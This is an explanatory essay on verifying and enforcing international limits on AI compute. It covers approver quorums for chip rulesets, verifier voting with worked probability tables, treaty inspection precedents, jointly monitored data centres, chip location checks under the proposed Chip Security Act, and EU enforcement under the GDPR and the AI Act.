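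Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a separate guarantee processor. This device would number or timestamp everything it signed, keep a record, and refuse to sign conflicting rulesets or extensions. Even a dishonest approver then couldn't approve two conflicting versions, so any two quorums would need to share only one member. Three approvers with a quorum of two could withstand one dishonest member, which is impossible without the numbering.

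Every approver would need the device, though. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) studies similar counters in computer networks and proves that a system of three members, one of whom may be dishonest, cannot be safe if even one member lacks a counter.

Aarne and Petrie leave the details of numbered signatures to further research, and some of them look hard. A state that kept a copy of its key outside the device could sign whatever it liked, so the other approvers would have to watch the device generate the key. But if no copies existed, a fire that destroyed the device would leave the state unable to sign. The device would also presumably sit in the territory of the state it was supposed to restrain. That state would have to break into only one device, which is less work than tampering with thousands of chips.

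### Changing what happens when rules expire

Expiry would be a weaker threat if chips fell back on a baseline ruleset, the minimum set of permitted uses described earlier, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. If it covered most uses of AI outside research, the approvers might not need extensions, which would rule out secret ones. States might also accept a k-of-n vote more readily, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could stay on the baseline. Major states would still object to losing frontier research indefinitely.

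The baseline is hard to set because one that is too generous gives the approvers little control, and one that is too strict hardly differs from a lock. Suppose it allows any computation on clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, the limit for undeclared clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, after three years those clusters will be able to do what once took 27 times as much computing, but the approvers can't force users to accept a lower baseline. The chips would also have to check that each small cluster had only a slow connection to the outside, or owners could join many clusters together.

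Approving particular models for permanent use carries a similar risk, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. Petrie and colleagues add that individual states could undermine the international rules if they could grant themselves these permissions.

Aarne and Petrie's idea is to accept a veto on purpose, but only for research chips. These chips would need every approver's consent to keep working (e = n), so any approver could stop them, and no group of approvers could secretly grant an extension without the rest. The idea would also rely on a baseline to keep the chips that run finished models from doing research.

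The split depends on telling research from ordinary use. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to spend 80% of a data centre's compute on running models and 20% on training, when in fact the whole site is training one new model. Chips that count operations could expose such a lie, but Petrie and Aarne expect automatic checks based on general patterns of use to produce both false positives and false negatives.

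Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to build one is to abolish forced updates, so that owners install an update only if it gives them something new. Rules then never expire, which prevents hostage-taking. A secret extension would be pointless, since the old rules would be stricter. Owners also need not fear that a future update will impose abusive rules.

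But the approvers couldn't tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, or make anyone install a security fix. They would have to start with very strict rules, which Aarne and Petrie can imagine happening after a major AI incident. Governments might ban all computations above a moderate size, then add exceptions for those they found safe. If every exception needed unanimous approval, the most cautious approver would set the limit.

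A ratchet could still put some pressure on owners to update. Research chips could send advanced models only to chips that prove they have newer firmware. Owners could keep the old version, but they wouldn't get the new models.

A ratchet limits what future rules may contain. Approvers might want other such limits, such as a ban on rules that favour particular states, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define this ban precisely enough for a chip to check it.

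Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement with no approvers, in which owners bind their own chips. A state would commit its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and couldn't revoke the commitment during that time, and the chips would prove the commitment to others. Two rivals could exchange such commitments a few chips at a time, so neither would have to commit its whole stock first. Each would also promise to renew well before the period ended, so a missed renewal would warn the other while the chips were still bound.

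## How many verifiers must agree that a rule was broken

If two rivals have committed their chips to a ruleset, both will notice a missed renewal, but most breaches would be less obvious. Suppose power meters show that a data centre is using far more electricity than its declared work requires. The owner blames a faulty cooling system, while a rival government thinks the owner is secretly training a banned model. Someone has to work out who is right before anyone can fairly impose a penalty.

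Treaties usually separate gathering evidence, finding a breach, and deciding how to respond. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, for example, inspectors report the facts, and a council of governments then considers whether there was a breach and what measures to take. In the data centre example, the meter readings are evidence, a vote that they prove illegal training is a finding, and a refusal to renew the chips' licences is a response. A government might accept the readings but not the finding, or accept the finding but oppose the response.

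A verification quorum is the number of independent verifiers that must agree before a breach counts as established. The verifiers could be national agencies, international inspectors or monitoring devices.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

Suppose five verifiers check a data centre for a training run above the agreed limit. Each has an 80% chance of detecting such a run if there is one, and a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake if there isn't. They work independently, so one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

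A quorum of three catches a real breach if at least three of the five verifiers detect it. There are ten ways to choose three verifiers out of five, so the chance of exactly three detections is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chance of exactly four is 41.0%, and the chance of five is 32.8%. The total chance of catching the breach is therefore 94.2%, allowing for rounding.

The last column of the table assumes that the verifiers check 1,000 data centres, of which 990 are honest:

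| Verifiers who must agree | Breaches detected | False alarms | Honest sites accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% | 224 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 22 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 1 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% | 0 |

A quorum of three works well here because it would catch about nine of the ten guilty sites and accuse only one honest site. With a quorum of two, more than two-thirds of the accused sites would be innocent. Requiring unanimity would almost never lead to a false accusation, but it would miss two out of three breaches.

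Repeated checks favour a higher quorum. With a quorum of one, monthly checks would give an honest site a 95% chance of being accused at least once in a year. With a quorum of four, they would still have a 98% chance of catching a three-month breach at least once, if each month's results are independent. However, each 30-day delay in catching a breach lets a data centre running at 10²⁰ operations a second do another 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP.

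Governments may also vote for political reasons. If two of the five verifiers always protect an ally, a quorum of three is reached only if the other three all detect the breach, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2%. With a quorum of four or five, the ally can never be found in breach. Lowering the quorum to two would bring the chance of detection back up to 89.6%.

But a low quorum makes it easier to frame a rival. If two verifiers always accuse a particular country, it would be found guilty every time under a quorum of two. A quorum of three would need only one honest mistake among the other three verifiers, which happens 14.3% of the time, while a quorum of four would reduce false findings to 0.7%. Negotiators have to decide whether they are more worried about verifiers shielding their friends or accusing their enemies.

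All these figures assume that honest verifiers make mistakes independently, which may not be true if they use the same power meters or the same copy of the network traffic. Suppose 4% of honest data centres produce a misleading reading that fools all five verifiers, and each verifier makes just enough separate mistakes to bring its own false alarm rate to 5%. A quorum of three would then accuse about 4% of honest data centres, roughly 35 times as many as if all their mistakes were independent. Requiring all five to agree wouldn't help, because they would all rely on the same misleading reading.

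Shared equipment can also hide breaches. If the meter that every verifier relies on fails to record 10% of breaches, no quorum can detect more than 90%, and an owner who tampers with the meter can deceive all the verifiers at once. Five verifiers who share one source of data therefore give a treaty much less protection than five who collect data independently.

It helps to set a lower quorum for starting an inspection than for finding a breach. For example, an alarm from any one verifier could send five inspectors to the site, and three of them would have to agree that there was a breach. If the inspectors were as accurate as the original verifiers and collected fresh evidence, they would still catch 94.2% of breaches, and false findings would fall from 0.12% to 0.03%. But inspectors would also visit 224 honest sites.

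### Who can send in the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections easy to start. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Council members may vote against a request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

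The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. According to the treaty text from the ban's monitoring organisation (CTBTO, 2023), an inspection needs at least 30 votes from a council of 51, and preparations stop if it doesn't get them within 96 hours. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection, even by abstaining. The accuser and the accused can't vote here either, so if both are on the council, 20 of the other 49 members are enough to block it.

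Once test ban inspectors have arrived, their inspection continues by default. They must send a progress report within 25 days, after which the council can end the inspection only if 26 members vote to do so. A group of 22 members could therefore prevent an inspection but couldn't end one already under way. Drilling for evidence needs a separate vote, also with 26 members in favour.

Neither procedure has a record of use. No state is publicly known to have requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its partners should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. States may hesitate partly because a rival could respond by demanding to inspect one of their own sites. An AI treaty could have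 the same problem, since the countries that most want to inspect each other's data centres also have the most to hide in their own.

The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so no state has been able to request an inspection under it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. States own and run the stations on their territory, but every member is entitled to all the data, raw and processed. This access makes it hard for a government to fabricate or withhold a reading.

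Members who share data in this way could all make the same mistake. The test ban network reduces that risk by measuring four things: ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material. An earthquake might look like an explosion in seismometer readings, but it wouldn't release the radioactive traces of a bomb. Members can also support a request for inspection with technical evidence from their own satellites and sensors.

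### From a finding to a penalty

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gather evidence about nuclear programmes, but the governments on the agency's 35-member Board decide whether a country has broken its obligations. A finding needs a simple majority of the votes cast, so if every member votes, it takes 18 votes against to block one.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. The BBC's *Global watchdog finds Iran failing to meet nuclear obligations* reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two didn't vote. That leaves 19 in favour. The IAEA (2025) resolution praises the inspectors' independence, but governments voted on what the inspectors' evidence meant.

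The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material was itself a breach, without having to establish that Iran was building a bomb. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, because a government that kept inspectors out of a data centre couldn't then escape a finding by pointing to the lack of evidence.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed. The Board did not refer the breach to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, because referral required a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that China, Russia and Niger opposed it, eight members abstained and one couldn't vote because it hadn't paid its dues, which leaves 23 of the 35 members in favour.

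A large majority on the Board doesn't guarantee action by the Security Council. A resolution there needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so Russia or China can block new sanctions alone. These two had also cast the only votes against a milder Board resolution on Iran in June 2024, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. However, permanent members don't always use their vetoes, and the Council imposed sanctions on Iran in a series of resolutions starting in 2006.

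The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. The deal lifted UN sanctions, but any participant could start a process called "snapback" by notifying the Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

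France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in late August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes on 19 September but received four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra 2025, UN News). Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A proposed six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, according to the United Nations, and the sanctions returned when the 30 days ran out.

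Snapback solved the problem of inaction, but it did not really require a quorum of verifiers to agree that Iran had broken the deal. The British representative told the Council that the process required only a participant's notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. France cited IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, but Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" and denied that they had any legal grounds for snapback. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the deal in 2018.

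Under an AI treaty with the same snapback rule, one hostile government could shut down a rival's chips with a false accusation. A safer rule would require, say, three of five independent verifiers to find a breach, after which the penalty would apply automatically unless governments voted to lift it. As with snapback, no government could veto the penalty, but the accuser would not get to decide whether a breach had occurred.

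| Decision | What it takes | Smallest group that can block it | Default | Has it been used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board finds a breach | Majority of votes cast | 18 of 35, if all vote | No finding | Yes, on Iran in 2025 |
| Security Council acts | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members | No new sanctions | Yes, on Iran from 2006 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | One member's request | 31 of 41 | Inspection goes ahead | No known request |
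| Test ban inspection | 30 of 51 votes | 22 of 51 | No inspection | No, the treaty isn't in force |
| Iran snapback | One participant's notice | 9 of 15, with no veto | Sanctions return | Yes, in August and September 2025 |

These procedures also take very different amounts of time. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a suspect data centre could do 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP during the 12 hours allowed for objections to a chemical weapons inspection. It could do 3.5×10²⁵ during the test ban council's 96 hours, and 2.6×10²⁶ during snapback's 30 days. In the 15 months between the IAEA Board's finding on Iran and its referral to the Security Council, it could do 3.9×10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. An AI treaty would probably need a temporary stop that takes effect while governments decide.

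### Monitoring equipment that rivals could trust

No voting rule will help if verifiers can't trust the evidence. Most evidence about a training run would come from electronic equipment inside the suspect's own data centre. If the suspect built the equipment, it could have rigged the readings, but it would have reason to fear espionage from equipment built by a rival.

Even a thorough inspection can't settle whether an advanced chip works only as claimed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that there is no known way to map them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't show that another is safe.

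Sampling can still uncover widespread tampering. If someone has altered 5% of the chips and examiners can reliably recognise an altered chip, taking apart 60 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. Sampling is much less useful if a single altered chip is enough to leak secrets or falsify a result.

Two rival blocs could avoid having to trust each other's hardware by using both sides' hardware at once. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and manufacture its own guarantee processor, the small computer that checks what an AI chip is doing. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. A bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processor couldn't exploit it without causing a mismatch. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed that the blocs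 weren't colluding.

Something still has to compare the two outputs, and both blocs would need to trust its protection against tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Engineers from one bloc might know how to open their own enclosure unnoticed, but they would still have to get through their rival's. Duplication would cost more, though Aarne and Petrie think that an increase in security costs from 5% to 10%, for example, wouldn't make the scheme unworkable.

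The two processors must match, which is a quorum of two out of two, so a failure in either one stops the chip. If each processor has a 1% chance of failing in a year, about 2% of devices would lock by accident. Three processors with a majority rule would reduce this to 0.03% if they failed independently. A bloc with a secret way to make its own processor misbehave could also use the matching rule to lock its rival's chips on purpose.

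A mismatch could instead raise an alarm without stopping anything. Harack and colleagues mention a version in which three devices record network traffic, one from each side and one from a trusted third party. If their records differ, everyone receives an alert. This version is better suited to gathering evidence, because people can investigate the mismatch before anyone loses the use of a data centre.

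Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc build the enclosures around the other's chips. Each would then have a strong incentive to build enclosures its rival couldn't open. They wouldn't extend this exchange to the guarantee processors, because of the risk of hidden flaws.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simple devices outside the AI chip, such as recorders on network cables. Factories could make these with older technology, which produces circuits simple enough for both sides to inspect. They think such devices might take only several months of focused work, far less than new features inside AI chips.

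They would also combine several kinds of measurement, as the test ban network does. Sensors could track power use, heat, sound and network traffic, and each could sign its readings with a separate key. A cheater would have to falsify all the readings consistently. But more sensors also create more ways for secrets to leak. Power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal some of the data a chip is processing, though it isn't feasible to recover that data from totals over longer periods.

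### A jointly verified data centre

Reliable sensors might show that a large computation took place without showing what it was. To find out, verifiers may need the developer's code, data and model, which few governments would hand to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose examining them in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. The process would go roughly like this:

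1. As the suspect's data centre works, it produces a "cryptographic commitment" to its code, data and results. This is a short string that works like a fingerprint, because it identifies the files without revealing them. The rival receives it immediately.
2. If the rival later wants a check, the suspect sends the actual files, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there calculate the fingerprints again. If they match the earlier ones, the suspect hasn't substituted other files.
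4. The computers run tests on the files. Both sides can review the testing program beforehand, but each can keep sensitive material hidden from the other.
5. Both sides learn the result, such as whether the run exceeded the limit, and the computers delete the files.

Verifiers could check a sample of computations, since checking all of them would take a lot of resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as part of "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and verifiers repeat some of the work to see whether the register is accurate. The operator then has to show that any unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run.

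For example, a data centre running at 10²⁰ operations a second can do about 3.2×10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, its operator has to account for about 97% of the chips' time. If ten such data centres could pool their unexplained time for one run, each would have to account for 99.7%.

Normally, nothing would enter or leave the neutral data centre unless both sides agreed. Harack and colleagues would prefer to put it in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. They also suggest building several in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close its own.

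Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory on its own, in case someone attacked the building to steal the files. But an accused state could use that right to destroy evidence just before an unfavourable result. Its rival would still have the fingerprints, but those alone can't show what the chips were doing. The treaty could require the accused state to send the same files to another neutral site within a few days, and treat refusal as a breach, much as the IAEA Board treated Iran's lack of cooperation.

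Software may not be able to judge every case. People could examine the difficult ones and report a single bit, meaning yes or no, but nobody can wipe their memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider banning these assessors from working for any government or major AI company for several years. They regard the most extreme option, making assessors live and work in isolation for years, as unworkable in most situations.

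The scheme covers only data centres that a state has declared and opened to monitoring, so finding secret sites would still depend on chip tracking, satellite images and intelligence agencies. It also becomes less reliable when an AI system uses the internet during the computation, because information can enter or leave through outside tools.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

No neutral data centre of this kind is publicly known to exist, nor is any AI chip with guarantee processors from two rival blocs. Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer "confidential computing", which is designed to hide code and data even from the machine's operator. But Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design the version on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a government with the chips in its own building could attempt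 such attacks.

Engineers are testing other parts on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system the company is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Like the inspection system described earlier, it copies network traffic and repeats calculations. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to erase memory.

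The same article describes a more adversarial project at Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of servers with H100 chips. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should make the results more credible than a company's tests of its own product. Both projects are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and a successful test wouldn't by itself persuade rival governments to trust the equipment.

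Researchers disagree about how long the rest will take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in 2024 and judged that most verification methods needed years of research. Harack and colleagues were more optimistic a year later. They thought work on building a neutral data centre could plausibly start at once, and that five years of serious effort could make rules on data centre computing verifiable. They also admitted that such a facility had security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

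Experts disagree even more about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible.

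## Distributed enforcement nodes and whose orders they follow

Even if every government trusted the monitoring equipment, they would still have to agree on who acts on its readings. Sensors, inspectors, cloud companies and the chips themselves are enforcement nodes. A treaty could create thousands of these nodes in dozens of countries and still leave every decision to one office. Power is shared only if some nodes are allowed to act without orders or to refuse them.

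### Three ways of connecting the nodes

In the simplest arrangement, nodes carry out orders from a central authority. Suppose a regulator receives reports from inspectors in 1,000 data centres and can tell any operator to cut the power. The regulator can stop or allow any training run, and adding another thousand inspectors wouldn't change that. A lazy inspector at one site does limited damage, because the regulator can send a better one. But if someone captures the regulator, all 1,000 operators will follow the wrong orders.

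If nodes instead act alone, their effectiveness depends on whether a developer needs all of them or can choose among them. A run at a particular site needs electricity, a building and working chips, so the power company, the operator and whoever licenses the chips can each stop it. If each had an independent 80% chance of recognising a forbidden run, only 0.8% of such runs would get past all three. But a developer turned away by one cloud company can try the next. If ten companies could host the run and each had an independent 10% chance of being lax, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was.

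The last possibility is that nodes act only after a joint decision by a quorum of k out of n agencies. A lax or captured agency then controls only one vote. But whoever brings the case to a vote or carries out the result can hold up a decision that everyone else supports.

| | A centre gives orders | Nodes act alone | Nodes decide jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a run? | The centre | Any node the run can't do without | n − k + 1 nodes if runs need k approvals; k nodes if a ban needs k votes |
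| Who can let one through? | The centre | One lax node, if the developer can choose | k nodes if runs need approval; n − k + 1 nodes if a ban needs votes |
| What if a node is lax or captured? | The centre can overrule or replace it | Runs that depend only on that node escape control | One vote is unreliable |
| What if a node is cut off? | It follows its last order or a default | The others carry on | One vote is missing |

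Cloud companies could fit into any of these columns. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises proposals for them to identify their customers, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. A company that only passes records to a regulator is part of a centre's network, while one that may refuse a customer on its own judgement acts alone, even if it submits the same records.

### Timing a chip's reply

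Plans to check the location of exported AI chips are a good test of the first arrangement. An expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

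The most promising way to check a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows the chip to be at most 100 kilometres away. A radio link at close to the speed of light would raise that limit to 150 kilometres.

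If a chip licensed for export to Singapore replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away by fibre, or 750 by the fastest possible link. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 by the fastest possible link.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might only be due to a congested network or a roundabout cable route, so a chip that fails a check meant to confirm it is near Singapore isn't necessarily in China.

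IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers the method much less precise than GPS but harder to deceive. It also finds that software alone could probably carry it out on chips in the near future, at relatively low cost, and that the checks would work best with a central register of chips, which IAPS also suggests. The private key is an obvious weak point, because anyone who extracted it could use a small device in Singapore to answer checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen.

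The servers have to be trustworthy too, because whoever controls one could make it record a fast reply that never arrived. If there were three servers near the site and two had to confirm each chip, a false confirmation would require falsifying the records of two servers. The servers would need different owners, because a chipmaker or ministry that owned all three could still falsify confirmations, even though the extra servers would protect against a breakdown.

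### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have been trying to require such checks since May 2025, when Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

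The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data centre chips that go to or move within foreign countries. Permitted mechanisms include timing replies from a "trusted landmark server", periodic on-site audits, and regular statements from a reliable company, usually an American one, that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions.

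Huizenga's text doesn't name an owner for the landmark servers, so they could belong to chipmakers, cloud companies or the government. It does let Commerce verify the owner and location of exported chips, keep a record of both, and demand the information it needs for that record from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. Commerce may also require companies to report any chip whose location the mechanism fails to confirm.

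The US Commerce Department would decide what to do with reports from what could be thousands of nodes around the world. The Commerce secretary must consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy, but none of them can block a decision. If the requirements burden American competitiveness too much and other conditions hold, the secretary can waive them after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Countries where the chips are located have no vote, although the rules should allow some flexibility where local law restricts the transfer of data.

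Even so, the nodes wouldn't give Commerce a way to stop a training run. The June text says nothing in it directs the department to require features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or "geofencing", which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Nor does it direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. A chip that failed its location check would keep working, and Commerce would have to respond in other ways, such as investigating the buyer or refusing the next shipment.

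If a foreign government blocked the servers' signals, every chip in the country would fail the check but keep running. The system is therefore safe against accidents but weak against a determined state. A captured server would do more harm, because it could confirm chips that had already left the country.

Enforcement would also depend on how many failed checks Commerce could follow up. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee's version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the bureau would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. If the rules covered a million exported chips and 1% failed to respond, each of the ten would have 1,000 chips to trace. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* already described the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

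Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's version for calling audits "periodic" without requiring surprise visits, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that several deadlines went from 180 days to a year, and wants the record of chip locations to be compulsory because a future treaty could use it. That last suggestion seems especially sensible, because finding a chip later is much harder than recording its first delivery. The June version is looser still in one respect, since it says the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks, where the committee's text said "includes".

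The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, a member of the association, didn't put this in writing or comment on it.

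A different objection is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, but it supports adding checks on customers rather than leaving chips untracked.

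The new US defence bill moves in that direction. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites a former White House official as saying the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. It would also place new requirements on businesses to track their chips. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act.

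These measures are not yet law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. He was the last legislator whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, when the House had not yet voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

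Foster intends to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence, verified before a chip could connect. The same network of nodes could then stop training runs, and one government would still control it.

### Data protection in Europe

The European Union has tried the other two arrangements on a large scale with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR protects personal data and doesn't limit compute, but enforcing it involves the same difficulty of getting independent national authorities to control companies that operate across borders.

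A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one "lead" data protection authority, in the country where it has its main European base. For Meta, Google and many other American technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the lead authority won't accept a serious objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each EU country has one vote.

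The Board first needs a two-thirds majority, which is 18 of 27, so any ten countries can block a decision. If it can't reach that majority by the deadline, which is at most two months, a simple majority of 14 is enough during the following two weeks, and the chair breaks a tie. Blocking a decision then takes 14 countries instead of ten, and lasting deadlock is very unlikely. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

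Most cross-border cases never get that far, but in several large ones the Board made Ireland impose a much heavier penalty than it had proposed:

| Case | Fine that Ireland proposed | Fine after the Board's decision | Time to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 | About 23 months |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million | 32 months |
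| Facebook, advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million | 55 months |
| Facebook, data sent to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion | About 33 months |

The times run from the start of Ireland's inquiry, except in the Facebook advertising case, where they run from the complaint. In that case the Board also rejected Ireland's view that Facebook could rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising.

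The joint vote corrected a lenient authority, but very late, mainly because Ireland was slow to produce a draft. It opened the WhatsApp inquiry in December 2018 and took two years to send the other authorities a draft, and they had nothing to vote on until then. The authorities argued about the draft for roughly five months, after which the Board settled the dispute in eight weeks.

For large training runs, a delay like this would defeat the purpose of the rule. A data centre running at 10²⁰ operations a second could do 8.4×10²⁷ FLOP in 32 months, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The lead authority would have no formal right to approve the run, but it could let the run finish by investigating slowly. Developers would also have a reason to base themselves wherever the authority was slowest.

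The EU has been trying to reduce that power. In January 2025 its General Court confirmed that the Board can order a lead authority to widen an investigation. From April 2027, a new regulation will limit most cross-border investigations to between 12 and 15 months, with up to 12 more months for the most complex. Even a 12-month investigation would be far too long for a training run that lasts one month.

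National authorities can act alone in an emergency, or when there is no lead authority. OpenAI had no base in the EU in March 2023, so Italy's regulator could act alone, and it quickly ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after making changes. The regulator had power only over Italy, so people in other countries could use ChatGPT throughout. A developer facing a similar order against a training run might simply move the run across the border.

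A case in Norway combined the two arrangements. Norway applies the GDPR without belonging to the EU and has no vote on the Board. On 14 July 2023 its authority used an emergency power to ban Meta for three months from showing Norwegians personalised advertising without their consent. It then asked the Board to act, and on 27 October the Board told Ireland to impose the ban throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). This took 105 days, compared with 55 months in the earlier case about Facebook's advertising, although Norway could build on that case's findings.

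An agreement on compute could copy this procedure by letting any member briefly suspend a suspicious run on its own territory while the members decide together whether to prolong the suspension. A lax authority elsewhere couldn't prevent this. If a hostile authority suspended a run, it couldn't make the suspension permanent, but a data centre might still lose three months of computing. A limit of about 14 days would be easier to accept, with the run resuming if the members didn't vote in time.

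### Why the AI Act is different

The EU enforces its rules for general-purpose AI models centrally. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of the models' developers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, but neither can overrule it. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI under the Act, such as helping employers choose staff.

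A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by moving from Germany to Ireland, and a case doesn't have to wait for a lead authority's draft and a round of objections. But no second authority can take over if the Commission is slow or reluctant. Under the GDPR, Norway could force a decision about Meta that Ireland hadn't taken. But a Norwegian or Italian official who thought a new model was dangerous would have to persuade the Commission and its small evaluation unit.

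The two laws therefore fail in different ways. Data protection law gives a company's home authority great influence over timing, while the AI Act gives the Commission great influence over everything. Courts can review the Commission's decisions, but rarely quickly enough to stop a training run that takes a few weeks.

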